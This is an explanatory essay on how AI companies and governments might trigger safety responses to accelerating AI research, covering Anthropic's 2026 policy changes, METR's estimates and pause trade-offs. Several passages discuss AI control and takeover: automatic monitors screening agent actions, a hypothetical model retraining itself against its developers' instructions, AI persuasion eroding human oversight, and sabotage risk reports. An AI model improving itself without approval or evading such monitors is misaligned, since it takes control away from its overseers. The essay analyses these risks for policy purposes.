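Each company applies the test to itself. OpenAI has to strengthen its security at the "High" level and halt further development at the "Critical" level until it has worked out adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends tighter security for its models and requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before large-scale internal use.

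If the extra speed from AI doubles every six months, as in Ana and Ben's example, research takes a year to go from twice its old speed to five times. A company that responds to a doubling could therefore act a year before one that waits for OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, even if their AI is identical.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Under Anthropic's original policy, crossing a threshold could stop work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic dropped this requirement in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI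 safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as good.

A smaller change in April affected the date more directly. Anthropic (2026) explained that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive. Version 3.1 specifies that it means capabilities. Anthropic described this as a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy. But in a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude as without AI. Anyone who used the productivity reading and believed the poll would have concluded that Anthropic had already passed the threshold.

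Anthropic now plans to record all critical AI development when it reaches the threshold, and to use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests for unwanted goals in its models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it had already met a related goal, for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule.

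The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But the trust's approval of the reviewers doesn't make their conclusions binding.

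### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

Anthropic's answer changed within a few months of 2026:

- In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 wasn't close to replacing its researchers and didn't meet the test for acceleration.
- In August, its risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version.
- In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic again found that it hadn't reached the threshold.
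- On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't meet the threshold either, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. Anthropic made the second statement in an amendment to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The amendment doesn't identify the future models or give a date for the doubling.

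To estimate the pace, researchers score each model on a combined index of benchmarks and plot the scores against time. They fit one trend to models from before October 2025 and another to later models, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. METR estimates this ratio at 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the benchmark data are too imprecise to show whether the pace has doubled.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline, which is another reason to doubt it. Anthropic compares its current pace both with what it would expect without significant AI help and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. If a company's scores used to rise by 10 points a year on average and now rise by 19, its pace is 1.9 times the old average. But if they once rose by 12 points a year for a long stretch without AI help, the current pace is only about 1.6 times that.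 Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in AI's usefulness.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Researchers can only estimate what would have happened at Anthropic over the past year without Claude. This is hard because the company was also hiring, buying chips, collecting data and finding new methods. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. 80,000 Hours adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it lasted.

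The same evidence can support different answers because the causes interact. If Claude helps a researcher find a better training method, Claude accounts for only part of the resulting speedup. If the company hires someone who uses Claude unusually well, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the person rather than Claude.

Staff surveys don't solve this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its case. The survey of model use had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions poorly. METR also criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

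If AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimates, it accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. At that share, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI's contribution alone amounted to a doubling. But Anthropic's test requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration, so the company can reach the threshold well before then. This makes the test easier to apply, since nobody has to know whether AI's share is 60% or 80%.

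### What can outsiders check?

Anyone can plot the scores of released models, and thezvi accepts that those scores alone could support the argument that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend. According to Infobae, they are also why METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

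METR saw those internal scores. It doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's report partly by arguing that explaining the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

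That worry is reasonable, but the November decision is almost impossible to check because Anthropic based it on expectations and redacted its forecasts for future models. METR did report that it had seen no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

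Even people who can see the data may recognise the change late. Anthropic admitted in its November filings that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. If its pace changed around October 2025, the company took about 13 months to declare the threshold met. At 1.9 times the old pace, it would have made about two years of ordinary progress in that time. Part of the delay was unavoidable, since AI may not have been the main cause at first and a trend has to last before anyone can recognise it. Allowing the company to act on an expected doubling can shorten the delay, but only by relying on evidence that is harder to verify.

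### Speed or permission?

In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed a very different test, quoted by Field and colleagues: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". This is a red line, a limit that should bring a strong response from developers or governments when an AI crosses it, though the scientists had no power to enforce it.

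Anthropic's test measures how fast AI improves, while the Beijing line depends on whether people permit the improvement. A company could make ten years of progress in one year without crossing the Beijing line, provided people approved and took part in each step. A small model that retrained itself overnight against its developers' instructions would cross it, even if the new version were hardly better. So one test might be met in 2026 and the other in 2030, or never.

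The Beijing line is useful for anyone who wants to act early, because an unauthorised attempt at self-improvement is a warning about the AI's behaviour and could come before any measurable acceleration. To apply the line, a company needs good records of what its systems did and what people allowed, but it doesn't need to know how fast it would have progressed without AI.

But approval could mean approving a whole experiment or each change within it. The people who started the Darwin Gödel Machine approved the experiment, but not each change the agents made to their own code over 80 rounds. If approving the experiment is enough, a company could approve "improve the next model" once and then leave its AI alone for a year. Requiring approval for every change would stop much of the research that companies already do.

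Anthropic's figures show how impractical step-by-step approval would be. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked their actions before they took effect. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 20,000. Only about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. Most of the monitored decisions had nothing to do with self-improvement, but a company would need some way to pick out the ones that did.

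A workable version might require a person to approve each new training run, each wider internal use of a model and each increase in what agents may do without asking. That would take much less work than approving every line of code, and auditors could check that it was done.

### What would governments act on?

Laws can use simpler triggers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company can work this out before training begins, without judging what the model can do. But the amount of computation doesn't measure whether AI is speeding up research. METR found a large acceleration at Anthropic that didn't come from faster growth in training compute.

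In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would go much further. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that companies would have to assess the risks before they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block training or internal use as well as commercial release. Amodei also wants limits on recursive self-improvement.

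Checking a model before internal use, rather than before release, prevents what could be weeks or months of unchecked use inside the company. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a takeoff has begun. But every frontier model would face the check, including those that turned out to be harmless, and regulators would need enough expertise to assess them quickly.

### The last chance to change the outcome

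Companies and governments could also choose a trigger based on Kokotajlo's point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This point might come years before an AI takeover.

He gives three examples of how this could happen:

1. A company has a superhuman AI that it hasn't released, and nobody knows how to make such systems safe. Other developers will soon build their own, and there isn't time to persuade them to stop.
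2. Many weaker AI systems have spread through the economy. They make so much money that governments can't slow them down, although safety research is falling behind.
3. AI has become so good at persuasion that people can no longer agree on whether there is a danger.

In the third example, AI may not be very capable at anything except persuasion. Kokotajlo also says that people could lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun.

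Anthropic's February rewrite is a mild example of options shrinking early. Because of competition, the company dropped its promise to pause about nine months before it declared the threshold for AI research met. That promise was the strongest response tied to the threshold. The company can still choose to pause, so this was not a point of no return.

A point of no return can't itself be the trigger, because anyone who waits for it has waited too long. It is more useful as a deadline to count back from:

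latest useful trigger = point of no return − time to notice − time to decide − time to act

Suppose a company takes three months to recognise an acceleration, two to agree on a response and twelve to secure its systems. The trigger then has to come at least 17 months before the point of no return. If research is running at twice its old speed, those 17 months bring as much progress as 34 months did before, so the company must prepare for much more advanced AI than it had at the trigger.

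This method's weakness is that nobody knows the date to count back from. Two people who agree about everything in Anthropic's data could still put the deadline five years apart, because the deadline depends on politics, competitors and safety research as well as on AI. The calculation does show that noticing, deciding or acting faster makes a later trigger safer.

### False alarms and late alarms

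A company that acts on an early trigger can lose time against its competitors. In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company was also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work. He said that no incident had prompted this, and that six weeks was substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so a six-week delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of it.

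Whether it is worth risking a false alarm depends on both the chance that the alarm is real and the chance that responding would prevent a disaster. Suppose a company would accept a ten-year delay to be certain of avoiding a disaster, and that a six-week pause has a 10% chance of preventing it if the alarm is real. The pause is then worthwhile if the alarm has at least a 12% chance of being real. If competitors carry on and the pause has only a 1% chance of preventing the disaster, it isn't worthwhile even when the alarm is certainly real.

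This is the best argument for Kaplan's position, but it also supports rules that apply to everyone, because a pause that achieves little when one company acts alone might achieve much more if its competitors paused too. The numbers are invented, though, and a company that wants to keep going has a motive to choose pessimistic ones.

A late trigger is less burdensome until it fails. There is some reason to expect triggers to come late, because even specialists underestimated the acceleration in 2026. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* also reports Anthropic's warning that development could outpace the company's ability to build and test safety measures. Once that has happened, even a trigger that works perfectly can only show that the company is behind.

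A company can tie different responses to different triggers. Reporting and record-keeping take little enough effort to start early, while a pause needs stronger evidence. In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers were divided over red lines, but almost all favoured greater transparency.

Anthropic did something like this before the February rewrite. Its policy then required a written case about the risks of sabotage and other misaligned behaviour once a model crossed a threshold for automated research. By late 2025 the company was finding it increasingly hard to establish that a model was below the threshold without relying on subjective judgements, so it promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. If a model hadn't crossed it, the company would have lost only the time spent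 writing the report.
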